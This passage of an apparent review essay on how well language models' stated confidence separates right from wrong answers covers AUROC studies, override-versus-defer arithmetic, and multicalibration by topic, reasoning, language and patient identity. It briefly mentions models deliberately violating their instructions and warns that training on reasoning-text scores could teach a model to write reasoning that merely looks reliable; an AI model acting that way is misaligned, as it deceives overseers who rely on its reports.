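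Earlier versions of the paper also reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew that finding in July 2026. His program had marked an answer right if it closely resembled a known correct answer, so it often marked a correct name wrong when the model put it inside a longer sentence. Compared with 1,200 human judgments, the program had missed 53 percent of one model's correct answers and 26 percent of another's. With the scoring corrected, Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7 to 56.0 percent, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four to third. The rank correlation between accuracy and information is now zero on the search questions and −0.80 on the trivia questions, which is weak evidence with only four models.

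The correction also affects other work. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), Cacioli used a similar scoring program on three of the same models and called Mistral a more capable discriminator than the instruction-trained Llama-3. On the corrected labels, Mistral's AUROC is 0.79 and Llama-3's is 0.83. The corrected program still makes mistakes, as humans judged 18.4 percent of the answers it rejected to be right. Any measure of discrimination depends on how answers are marked, so a marking error that is more common for one model than another can reverse a ranking.

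### How well models discriminate

Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers to factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. In one study they reviewed, which measured how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, the AUROC averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. The AUROC was at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini when it wrote biographies.

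These models are old, but newer ones mostly have AUROCs in the same range. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 models on up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.81, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.77 and GPT-5.4 0.65. The small open model GPT-oss-20B had 0.79, so a more capable model does not necessarily discriminate better.

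The most recent figures come from *EarthRecord* (2026), in which models worked as agents to answer questions about land change in four decades of satellite images and stated a confidence with each answer. The table covers 226 of the questions.

| Model | AUROC | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Runs with confidence of 0.9 or more | Accuracy of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
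| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.9% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 45.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 41.3% | 96.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 89.1% | 84.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 discriminated best, but an assistant with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would almost never act on that model's answers. At the same threshold, the assistant would keep almost half of GPT-6 Astra's answers, with an error rate of about 1%, and nine tenths of Gemini 3 Flash's, with an error rate of 15%. Developers therefore can't reuse one model's threshold for another until they have recalibrated both models.

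Some results are higher. In the medical comparison that included Solar Decide and Kev 4B, JEV 1.13 had an AUROC of 0.901 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions 0.895. GPT-5 reached 0.919 in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), but it got only about six of the 108 questions wrong, so the figure depends heavily on its confidence in those few answers. GPT-5.5 made no errors on that test, which left its AUROC undefined. The rheumatology study gave no AUROC for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on one of its tests because it calculated one only for models with at least five wrong answers. As models improve, they make too few errors on easy tests for discrimination to be measured.

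Results for models that reason at length before answering can be much lower. Khanmohammadi and colleagues collected 347,496 written solutions from six open reasoning models on questions in medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general knowledge. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.603. The best method, a classifier that read the whole solution, reached 0.672. More elaborate classifiers, including some that represented the reasoning steps as a network, did no better than simple ones. This test is harder than most because the test datasets were unfamiliar. A language model also marked the open answers, which carries the risk of error that Cacioli's correction illustrates.

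Wrong answers with high confidence are also common when a model has the relevant documents. Sánchez gave finance and insurance tasks to models from six developers, and 72 percent of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. Only 9 percent had less than 50. An override rule that relied on stated confidence would let most of the errors through.

### Is there a lasting limit?

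Yona and colleagues simulated how many right answers a model loses when it can decline to answer but discriminates imperfectly. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong, and drew the confidence scores of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions that gave an AUROC of 0.71. They recalibrated the scores almost perfectly, so that any remaining loss had to come from the overlap. To bring wrong answers down from 25 to 5 percent of all questions, the model had to discard 52 percent of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to discard about 28 percent, and the loss fell below 5 percent only at 0.95 or higher.

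The 5 percent is a share of all questions, including those the model declined. Out of 100 questions, the model in the simulation gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones and leaves 59 unanswered, so about one in eight of its answers is wrong. The exact share of right answers lost depends on how the confidence figures are distributed as well as on the AUROC. If the sorting model declined the 500 questions with a confidence of 0.55, it would lose 37 percent of its right answers and cut wrong answers to 2.5 percent of all questions. For this reason, Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve of errors against right answers instead of reporting an AUROC.

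Some researchers conjecture that models will continue to have trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones, because they may be fundamentally unable to separate all their errors from what they know. The conjecture is about factual questions that a model answers from memory, especially about obscure people and things. Kalai and Vempala showed in 2024 that a calibrated model must sometimes make up facts when nothing else it knows bears on whether they are true. Experiments also support the conjecture. Probes that detect truth in a model's activations tend to fail on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Training models to confess deliberate violations of their instructions did not teach them to report factual errors. On a 2025 benchmark of short factual questions, models either answered nearly everything and made many errors, or declined often and withheld many right answers.

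These experiments show that current methods fall short, but not that no method can succeed. Yona and colleagues consider the objection that models may contain better information about truth than researchers have managed to extract. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives it some support. In both model families it tested, a probe on the activations had higher resolution than the model's stated confidence, so some of the information does not reach the user. Yona and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that a general solution would need a single internal marker of truth that also covered rare facts, and they doubt that one exists. The results of Khanmohammadi and colleagues are consistent with this doubt. Adding complexity to their classifiers did not help, and they suspect that the activations they used held too little information.

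Longer reasoning and repeated attempts are better evidence against the limit. Del and colleagues ran three open reasoning models several times on each question and averaged the stated confidence with the agreement between runs. In mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.71 for the stated confidence on a single run to 0.84 for the combination over two runs and 0.88 over eight. In the humanities it rose from 0.69 to 0.75 and then 0.77, and in law from 0.57 to only 0.68 after eight runs. The difference between subjects makes sense if extra runs work as a check. A model can solve an equation again and notice that the results disagree, but it cannot work out the birthplace of a minor painter from other facts, and it may recall the same wrong town every time. The gains therefore don't refute the conjecture, which applies to facts that a model has to remember.

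Search tools are the most obvious way around the limit, because a model that looks a fact up does not have to rely on its memory. Yona and colleagues answer that the model still has to know when to search and how much to trust what it finds. The first point is weak for disputes with users, because the user's disagreement can itself trigger a search, which a developer can build in without any measure of confidence. In the exchange with Karpathy, a search settled the matter as soon as the tool was on. The second point is stronger, because search results can conflict or be wrong, and an assistant that has read them still needs to judge whether its answer is right. Sánchez's models were given the documents and still stated high confidence in most of their errors. Access to evidence makes a model right more often, but the model's confidence may be no better at picking out the errors that remain.

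The conjecture is therefore plausible for obscure facts that a model answers from memory, but unproven for other questions. Except in cases with too few errors to measure, every AUROC in the studies above is below 0.95, the level at which the simulated cost becomes small. A developer who builds an override rule today therefore has to allow for many errors getting higher confidence than right answers. Yona and colleagues propose that the assistant hedge its doubtful answers instead of withholding them.

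## How much discrimination is worth when the user is often right

Discrimination helps an assistant decide when to override a user, but how much it helps depends on how often the user is right. Suppose the flat model and the sorting model each answer 1,000 questions, with a user who is right 80 percent of the time whatever the model's confidence. (Real users' accuracy usually varies with the model's confidence, which changes the results.) The questions have many possible answers, such as the year of a treaty, and a false override is as bad as a wrongful deference. The best rule is therefore the one with the highest joint accuracy, the share of questions on which the assistant backs the right answer.

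If wrongly overriding the user and wrongly deferring are equally bad, the assistant should override when its answer is more likely to be right than the user's, which here means when its confidence is above 0.80.

### Four models and one user

The flat model gives every answer a confidence of 0.75. This is below the user's accuracy of 0.80, so the assistant should always defer, and joint accuracy is 0.80.

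The sorting model has a confidence of 0.95 on half of its answers and 0.55 on the other half. The user is right 80% of the time, so the assistant should override on the first half and defer on the second, which gives a joint accuracy of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.875. On the 500 high-confidence questions, the model alone is right on 95 and the user alone is right on 20, so overriding gains a net 75 correct answers. If false overrides did more harm than wrongful deference, the assistant should still override on these questions as long as the harm was less than 95/20 = 4.75 times as great.

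An inflated model ranks its answers exactly as the sorting model does, so its AUROC is also 0.77, but it reports confidence of 0.99 instead of 0.95 and 0.85 instead of 0.55. Both confidence levels exceed the user's accuracy of 0.80, so the assistant overrides the user on every question. Joint accuracy is then 0.75, which is worse than always deferring. On the questions marked 0.85, overriding gains 55 answers that only the model gets right and loses 180 that only the user gets right.

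Recalibration solves this problem completely. There are only two confidence levels to fit, and Platt scaling (a = 0.96, b = −1.46) changes 0.99 to 0.95 and 0.85 to 0.55, which raises joint accuracy to 0.875.

Servajean and Servajean give a more extreme example of the same fault, a participant who reports 100 percent confidence in every right answer and 99 percent in every wrong one. Discrimination is perfect, but an assistant that reported confidence this way and took the figures at face value would override this user every time. If it were right on 75 percent of questions, joint accuracy would be 0.75. If it overrode the user only when its confidence was above a threshold between the two figures, joint accuracy would be 0.95. No rule could do better with this assistant and this user, because on 5 percent of the questions both are wrong.

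The weak model is perfectly calibrated. It gives 0.75 to half of its answers and 0.25 to the other half, so it is right on half of the questions overall. Its AUROC is 0.75, almost as high as the sorting model's, and its resolution is 0.0625, above the sorting model's 0.04. But its confidence never exceeds the user's accuracy of 0.80, so the assistant should always defer, and joint accuracy is 0.80, the same as with the flat model. AUROC and resolution measure how well a model's confidence separates its better answers from its worse ones, not whether its best answers are more likely to be right than the user's.

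### Changing the user

The table shows the joint accuracy of each of the four models when paired with users of different accuracy. The assistant overrides the user whenever the model's reported confidence is higher than the user's accuracy.

| User is right | Flat | Sorting | Inflated | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
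| 80% | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.90 |
| 97% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Discrimination helps only when the user's accuracy lies between the model's accuracy on its least confident answers and its accuracy on its most confident ones. For the sorting model, that range is 55 to 95 percent. If the user is right half the time, the assistant should override on every question, because even the sorting model's least confident answers are right 55 percent of the time. If the user is right 97 percent of the time, the assistant should never override, because even the sorting model's most confident answers are right only 95 percent of the time. In both cases, the flat and sorting models do equally well.

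Within that range, the gain over the better of the two fixed policies is largest, at 10 points, when the user and the model are both right 75 percent of the time. It shrinks to 2.5 points when the user is right 60 or 90 percent of the time. The inflated model matches the sorting model at 90 percent only because 0.90 happens to fall between its two inflated figures.

For any calibrated model, joint accuracy under the best rule is

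joint accuracy = u + Σ w × max(r − u, 0)

where u is the user's accuracy, w is the share of answers at each level of confidence, and r is the model's accuracy at that level. Only the levels where r is above u add anything. This explains why two models with the same AUROC can differ in value. The third model from the comparison of thresholds, with 400 answers at a confidence of 1 and the rest at 0.583, has the same AUROC as the sorting model. With a user who is right 97 percent of the time, it raises joint accuracy to 0.982, while the sorting model adds nothing. With a user who is right 60 percent of the time, the sorting model is better, at 0.775 against 0.76.

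The threshold itself has a longer history in research on people who take advice from AI. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who can either accept a classifier's recommendation or do the task herself. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and doing the task costs λ in time and effort. If she is right with probability a on every case, she should accept the recommendation when the classifier's confidence is at least

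a − λ/(1 + β)

With a = 0.80, β = 1 and λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75, so she should sometimes accept a recommendation slightly less reliable than her own judgment to save effort. A user who has already answered has already made that effort, so the rule used here sets λ to zero, which makes the threshold equal to the user's accuracy.

### A formula for joint accuracy

Real models use more than two levels of confidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) derive joint accuracy for a model whose confidence varies continuously. They convert each confidence figure to log-odds and assume that the log-odds of the right answers form one bell curve and those of the wrong answers another, with the same spread. The user is right at the same rate on every question. With u for the user's accuracy and m for the model's, their formula is

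joint accuracy = u × [m × Φ(z) + (1 − m) × Φ(z + d)] + m × [1 − Φ(z)]

z = [ln(u/(1 − u)) − ln(m/(1 − m))]/d − d/2

Here d is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, so it measures discrimination. (It differs from d′, which describes the evidence for one answer or the other.) The AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

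The formula follows from a few steps:

1. The assistant should switch from the user's answer to the model's at the confidence where the model's chance of being right equals u.
2. At any point on the log-odds scale, the odds that the model is right are m/(1 − m) times the ratio of the heights of the two curves. The logarithm of that ratio is zero halfway between the peaks and rises by d for each standard deviation above that point.
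3. The switch point is therefore [ln(u/(1 − u)) − ln(m/(1 − m))]/d standard deviations above the halfway point.
4. The peak of the right answers is d/2 above the halfway point, so the switch point is z standard deviations from that peak and z + d from the peak of the wrong answers.
5. Φ(z) is then the share of the model's right answers that fall below the switch point, and Φ(z + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The user decides all of these cases and is right on a fraction u of them. Above the switch point, the assistant keeps the model's answer, and it is right whenever the model is.

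With m = 0.75, u = 0.80 and an AUROC of 0.77, d is 1.04 and z is −0.25, so 40 percent of the model's right answers and 79 percent of its wrong ones fall below the switch point. The user decides the questions below that point, which are half of the total, and gets 80 percent of them right. This contributes 0.399 to joint accuracy. The model's right answers above the switch point contribute another 0.448, so joint accuracy is 0.847. The table shows how joint accuracy changes with discrimination.

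| AUROC | d | Share of questions on which the assistant uses the model's answer | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 24% | 0.807 |
| 0.77 | 1.04 | 50% | 0.847 |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 62% | 0.887 |

Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.60 for the stated confidence of open reasoning models. With this user, an AUROC of 0.60 improves on always deferring by less than one percentage point. An AUROC of 0.90, which only a few models reached in the published tests, improves on it by almost nine.

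The formula gives a joint accuracy of 0.847. The sorting model achieves 0.875 with the same AUROC because its confidence distribution has a different shape. It never gives an answer a confidence near 0.80, where the choice between the assistant's answer and the user's matters least, while the formula's bell curves put many answers there. The bell curves also have infinite tails, so a few answers always have a confidence high enough to justify an override. When the user is right 97 percent of the time, these overrides raise joint accuracy only to 0.9703, a gain too small to matter.

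Calibration does not appear in the formula because Li and Steyvers assume that whoever applies the rule knows how often the model is right at each level of confidence. The results are therefore upper limits for a model that fits the assumptions. An assistant that uses an overconfident model's confidence figures without correcting them will fall short of these limits.

### The dot experiment

Li and Steyvers tested the effect of discrimination on 110 people in the United States. In each of 100 trials, participants watched a three-second animation of falling dots in four colors and judged which color was the most common. The most common color had 150 dots, and the others had 100 each. Participants gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. They saw the correct answer after each trial.

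The experimenters chose the accuracy and AUROC of five assistants in advance and randomly assigned each participant to one of them. Here the person decides whom to follow, whereas under an override rule the assistant decides, but the arithmetic is the same. The last column of the table shows the formula's result when u is set to each group's initial accuracy.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | Participants' accuracy before advice | Participants' accuracy after advice | Formula |
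|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Among the four assistants with an accuracy of 0.66, higher discrimination led to higher final accuracy, and the effect was statistically significant. Higher discrimination also raised the chance that a participant would end up more accurate than both the assistant and her own first answers.

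The participants mostly scored slightly below the formula, even though they knew how sure they were on each trial and the formula uses only their average accuracy. Perfect use of both sets of confidence figures would have given higher scores than those in the last column. The participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn how far to trust the assistant's confidence. Users of a chat assistant seldom get such feedback. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, note that people often trust an AI more when it reports high confidence, even when its information is inaccurate. A developer can avoid that mistake for the user by recalibrating the confidence before applying an override rule.

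A second test, in Li and Steyvers's *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, is closer to an override rule because a program made the choice. They took existing data in which people and image classifiers had labeled distorted photographs, and formed 4,000 pairs of one person and one classifier. For each image, the program looked up how often the person and the classifier had each been right at that level of confidence, and chose the answer of whichever had been right more often. The resulting accuracy correlated at 0.92 with the accuracy the theory predicted.

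For classifiers and people of a given accuracy, an increase of 0.1 in the classifier's AUROC was associated with an increase of only about 0.7 percentage points in joint accuracy, while the theory predicted 1.5. The true gain may be smaller still, because the program's records came from the same 200 images per pair on which the researchers tested it, whereas a developer has to estimate those records on past questions and apply them to new ones.

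### When a less accurate model helps more

Better discrimination can make up for lower accuracy. When the user is right 80 percent of the time, the formula gives a joint accuracy of 0.847 with a model that is right 75 percent of the time and has an AUROC of 0.77, and 0.863 with a model that is right only 65 percent of the time but has an AUROC of 0.90. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion scenario.

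The less accurate model is more useful here because its additional errors are below the switch point, where the assistant defers to the user and errors do no harm. Out of 1,000 questions, the more accurate model has 448 right answers and 53 wrong ones above the switch point, while the less accurate model has 446 right and only 32 wrong.

This works only if the user can handle those cases. With a user who is right half the time, the more accurate model does better, at 0.766 against 0.740. The two models do equally well when the user is right about 64 percent of the time. If the user is almost never right, the assistant should always use the model's answer, so only the model's accuracy matters.

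In the dot experiment, the assistant with an accuracy of 0.55 and an AUROC of 0.99 raised participants' accuracy to 0.78. Participants did significantly worse with the three assistants that had an accuracy of 0.66 and AUROCs of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89. This is good evidence that inversion can happen with real people, but the assistant needed almost perfect discrimination. No language model in the published tests has reached that level on a test with enough errors to measure it.

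Bansal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training classifiers directly for team performance. On an artificial dataset designed to show the effect, a linear classifier trained this way was 16.5 points less accurate than one trained in the usual way, but the team's score, based on actual outcomes, rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On the four real datasets, covering credit, repeat offending and hospital deaths, the same kind of training lowered that score every time. The team did better there only on a score that also gives credit for the classifier's confidence in the correct label. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the real datasets found gains of less than one point on two and losses on the other two. There is therefore only weak evidence that a developer could benefit from trading accuracy for discrimination on real tasks.

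Developers may also seldom have to choose between accuracy and discrimination, because the two tend to rise together. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of open language models on a reading-comprehension test and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUROC. But three versions of Llama had low accuracy and a high AUROC on that test, and the small GPT-oss-20B discriminated better than GPT-5.4 on MMLU. So the most accurate model may not be the best at choosing when to disagree with a user who knows the subject well.

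### A test with a language model

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, applied confidence thresholds to GPT-5-mini. They collected answers from the model and from more than 420 lay participants to questions on academic subjects, factual searches, long texts and detecting deception. They used 40 percent of the questions to recalibrate the model's and the participants' confidence and to choose thresholds. They then tested several rules for choosing between the model's answer and the participants' majority answer on the remaining 952 questions.

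The model alone was right on 68.9 percent of the test questions and the participants on 49.9 percent. The best rule reached 69.3 percent, about four more correct answers than the model alone, and the researchers acknowledge that their study was far too small to detect an effect of that size. Recalibration had worked in the usual sense, cutting the expected calibration error of the model's stated confidence from 0.182 to 0.077.

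Xu and colleagues partly blame the model's confidence, which they say had a similar distribution for right and wrong answers. Their other figures suggest that it separated the two better than that. After recalibration, the model's Brier score was 0.174, compared with 0.214 for a constant forecaster with the same accuracy. This improvement of 0.040 matches the sorting model's, but the sorting model gains nothing with a user who is right half the time, and these participants were right about that often. They also did badly on the questions that were hard for the model. On the 122 test questions from the group with the lowest confidence, the model was right 37.7 percent of the time and the participants 35.2 percent, so deferring to them even there would have lowered accuracy slightly. We can therefore learn little from the result about how a confidence threshold would work with expert users,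 whom the study did not include.

Three of the four extra right answers came from a single benchmark, FACTS Search, which asks factual questions that people can look up. The model was right on 86.7 percent of those questions and the participants on 69.4 percent. On the 20 questions where the model was least confident, the participants were more accurate, as a gain requires, with 45 percent right against the model's 30 percent, though 20 questions are too few to establish the size of the difference. On the three deception benchmarks, every measure of confidence that the researchers tried had an AUROC of about 0.50. Participants were slightly more accurate than the model on one of them, 83.3 percent against 81.7, but a rule based on the model's confidence could not identify the cases in which they were right and it was wrong.

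## Calibration within groups, and how fine the groups can be

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, and gets 800 right. It is perfectly calibrated. Half of the questions are about the capitals of US states, and the model is right on 95 percent of them. The other half ask which academic paper proved a certain theorem, and it is right on only 65 percent. Its confidence is 15 points too low on the capitals and 15 points too high on the citations, and the two errors cancel. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, use this pair of topics to explain why ordinary calibration promises too little for language models, whose accuracy varies widely from one kind of task to another. (The percentages are only illustrative.)

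If a user is right 75 percent of the time on both topics, the assistant's confidence of 0.80 is higher, so it overrides the user on every question and joint accuracy is 0.80. Overriding only on the capitals and deferring on the citations would raise joint accuracy to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.85. If the user's errors are independent of the model's, overriding everywhere also produces 150 false overrides, 131 of them about citations. The confidence is the same on both topics, so no threshold can separate them, and the developer has to use the topic as well.

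### What multicalibration requires

A model is calibrated on a group g if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level within that group:

P(correct | confidence = c, question in g) = c

Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed it in *Multicalibration* (2018) as a measure of fairness, meant to keep predictions meaningful for every part of a population that a given class of computations can identify. The groups may overlap. For example, a question can be about mathematics and also require high-school knowledge, and the assistant's confidence must then be right on average in both groups. A developer can also build groups from information about the user, such as how sure the user claims to be.

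A weaker condition, called multiaccuracy, only requires each group's average confidence to equal its average accuracy. This is not enough for an override rule. Suppose that in one group half of the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80 percent of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 70 percent of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.75, but an assistant with a threshold of 0.85 would contradict users with answers that are right only 80 percent of the time.

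Real models never meet the condition exactly, so the definition needs a tolerance, α. Detommaso and colleagues take the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level, average it over the group, and require that

(group's share of all questions) × (group's average squared gap) < α

In the example, each half has a share of 0.5 and a squared gap of 0.15² = 0.0225, and their product is 0.01125. The model therefore fails at a tolerance of 0.01 and passes at 0.02.

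Because of the first factor, the condition is much looser for small groups. A group that makes up 1 percent of the questions passes at a tolerance of 0.01 almost no matter how wrong the model's confidence is, because a squared gap cannot exceed 1. At a tolerance of 0.001, the model's confidence on that group could still be off by about 30 points. A developer who reads that a model is "approximately multicalibrated" therefore needs to know the tolerance and the size of the smallest group that matters.

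### The correction algorithm

Recalibration can fix each confidence level separately, because no answer belongs to two levels. Overlapping groups rule that out, since a change for one group also affects the others. The standard algorithm therefore makes one correction at a time:

1. The developer collects questions with known answers. For each one, she records the model's confidence, rounded to a grid such as whole hundredths, and the groups to which the question belongs.
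2. For every combination of a group and a confidence level, she computes the gap between accuracy and confidence. She squares it and multiplies it by the combination's share of all answers.
3. If every group is within the tolerance, she stops. Otherwise she takes the combination with the largest product and shifts the confidence of all its answers by the gap.
4. She rounds the new figures to the grid and returns to step 2.

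When a new question arrives, the assistant's software applies the same shifts in the same order, so it has to know which groups the question is in.

With a tolerance of 0.01, the example takes two rounds, one raising the confidence on the capitals to 0.95 and the other lowering it on the citations to 0.65. When groups overlap, correcting one group can force the algorithm to correct another again. Suppose users asked 100 of the 500 capitals questions in a language other than English, and the model was right on 87 percent of those and 97 percent of the rest. With a much smaller tolerance, the algorithm would next lower the confidence on the non-English questions from 0.95 to 0.87. The model would then be underconfident on the 400 capitals questions left at 0.95, so the algorithm would have to return to the capitals group and raise the confidence on those to 0.97.

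The process ends because each shift lowers the Brier score. Before a shift, the average squared error in a combination is (c − r)² + r(1 − r), where c is its confidence and r its accuracy. The shift sets c equal to r and removes the first term, so the score for the whole set falls by exactly the product computed in step 2. Rounding then raises the score slightly, but each round still produces a net decrease of at least α²/4. The score starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, so the algorithm stops in fewer than 4/α² rounds. That limit is 40,000 for a tolerance of 0.01, though the example needed only two.

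### Splitting a level adds resolution

The two shifts lower the model's Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375. The reliability term was zero from the start, so the whole improvement of 0.0225 comes from resolution. The AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.73, although the model's answers don't change.

Platt scaling could not have done this, because it gives answers with the same original confidence the same adjusted confidence. The multicalibration algorithm also uses the group, which the original confidence did not reflect. Correcting opposite errors at the same confidence level therefore improves discrimination as well as calibration within groups, because it moves the better answers above the worse ones.

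Whether multicalibration improves discrimination depends on the choice of groups. If the model were right on 80 percent of the questions in both halves, the flat confidence of 0.80 would already be multicalibrated but would discriminate no better than chance. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, prove a condition that additional groups must meet to lower the final Brier score. Either they must offer a larger correction than any existing group at some round, or the finished predictor must still be outside the tolerance on them. Meeting this condition does not guarantee an improvement, because the algorithm always takes the largest correction available, which can give a worse result than another order.

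More resolution also does not always improve overrides. As with the sorting model, the split helps only with users whose accuracy is between the two levels, here 65 and 95 percent.

### Topics and reasoning

Most questions to a chat assistant carry no labels, so Detommaso and colleagues had to create the groups. One method converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then clusters questions with similar numbers. The other has a language model answer yes/no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involves mathematics. They tested four open models on six sets of questions. The starting confidence was the probability a model gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct.

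The basic algorithm did badly. On all six sets it had a higher Brier score on new questions than a version of Platt scaling that used no groups. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because some combinations of group and confidence level held too few answers to estimate their accuracy. They made three changes:

- Each correction covers all answers in a group above or below a given confidence, which gives larger samples.
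- It rescales those answers instead of shifting them all by the same amount.
- The algorithm stops when the score on held-out questions no longer improves or the next sample is too small.

With these changes, the average Brier score on MMLU fell from 0.305 to 0.225, but scaling without groups reached 0.228. On a set of mathematics questions, the two methods tied. Compared with scaling without groups, grouping lowered calibration error in all 16 MMLU subjects, but by less than 0.004 in twelve of them. Most of the benefit in this experiment came from ordinary recalibration.

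Fedorova and colleagues found larger gains by adding groups based on how the model reasoned. Many recent models work toward an answer in a written chain of thought before they reply. The researchers had a language model answer yes/no questions about these texts, such as whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step independently. They ran the algorithm on Qwen3-8B's answers to four sets of questions, using topic groups alone, reasoning groups alone, and both together. The table gives the Brier scores on held-out questions.

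| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Recalibration without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning groups to topic groups cut the score by 4.5 to 15.0 percent. On three of the four sets, reasoning groups alone did better than topic groups alone. They also gave better calibration within topics than recalibration without groups did, although the algorithm never used the topic labels. This suggests that the confidence errors depended on how the model reached an answer as well as on the subject.

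One case from the study resembles the capitals and citations. Among MMLU answers on computer security with a confidence between 0.70 and 0.80 after correction for topic, average confidence was 76.1 percent and accuracy was 74.7 percent. Accuracy was 50.0 percent when the reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6 percent when it did not, although average confidence was about 76 percent in both groups. Suppose a user is right on 75 percent of the questions in each group. An assistant that always overrode the user would be right 75 percent of the time. If it deferred when its reasoning included several plausible answers, it would be right about 84 percent of the time. The percentages imply group sizes of only 34 and 53, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap of 40 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

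The reasoning text only has to differ between right and wrong answers, and does not have to be a faithful account of what the model computed. Developers can use it to score answers as long as they do not also train the model on those scores, because that could teach it to write reasoning that looks reliable.

### People, languages and patients

Some groups are harder to anticipate because they concern the people in the question or the person asking it. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for the birth years of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. Over all the people, confidence was close to accuracy at every level. Calibration was also satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people, and it was better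 for well-known people than for obscure ones. Agreement between samples can therefore be well calibrated overall and still be badly calibrated for some groups. Recalibrating each subgroup separately improved the Brier score.

Calibration also varies by language. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of open models on exam questions in English and in human translations into 14 other languages. Llama 3 had an ECE of 4.6 percent in English and an average of 23.1 percent in the other languages. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3, at 12.1 percent in English and 13.7 percent elsewhere, which the researchers link to its training data in 119 languages. Olmo3 was poorly calibrated in every language, and slightly worse in English. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, was also lower outside English for all eight families, and Llama 3's dropped from 0.80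 to 0.64. Recalibration by language would therefore correct the level of a model's confidence but leave it less able to distinguish its errors from its correct answers in languages other than English.

"Languages other than English" is itself too broad a group. Llama 3 was underconfident in these languages taken together, but in Chinese its ECE was 41.9 percent and its accuracy only 23.1 percent. Because confidence cannot go below zero, underconfidence can account for at most 23.1 points of that error, so at least 18.8 points must come from overconfidence. An assistant that raised its confidence equally in every language other than English would override Chinese speakers even more often when it was wrong.

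For most of these languages, Zhou and colleagues got better-calibrated confidence from one of the model's later intermediate layers than from its final layer, which produces the answer. Their best method chooses the layers and fits the recalibration separately for each language.

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both to 2,364 questions from US medical licensing exams. The sentence was not meant to affect the answer. Nine models answered the original and altered questions, and the researchers derived confidence from the agreement between ten runs. When the added sentence was "The patient identifies as homosexual," accuracy fell in all nine models, by 1.4 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.2 for OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, though the change was not statistically significant for two of the nine. The Brier score rose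 by 6 percent for GPT-5.1 and 32 percent for OpenBioLLM-70B. The researchers conclude that identity markers damage calibration.

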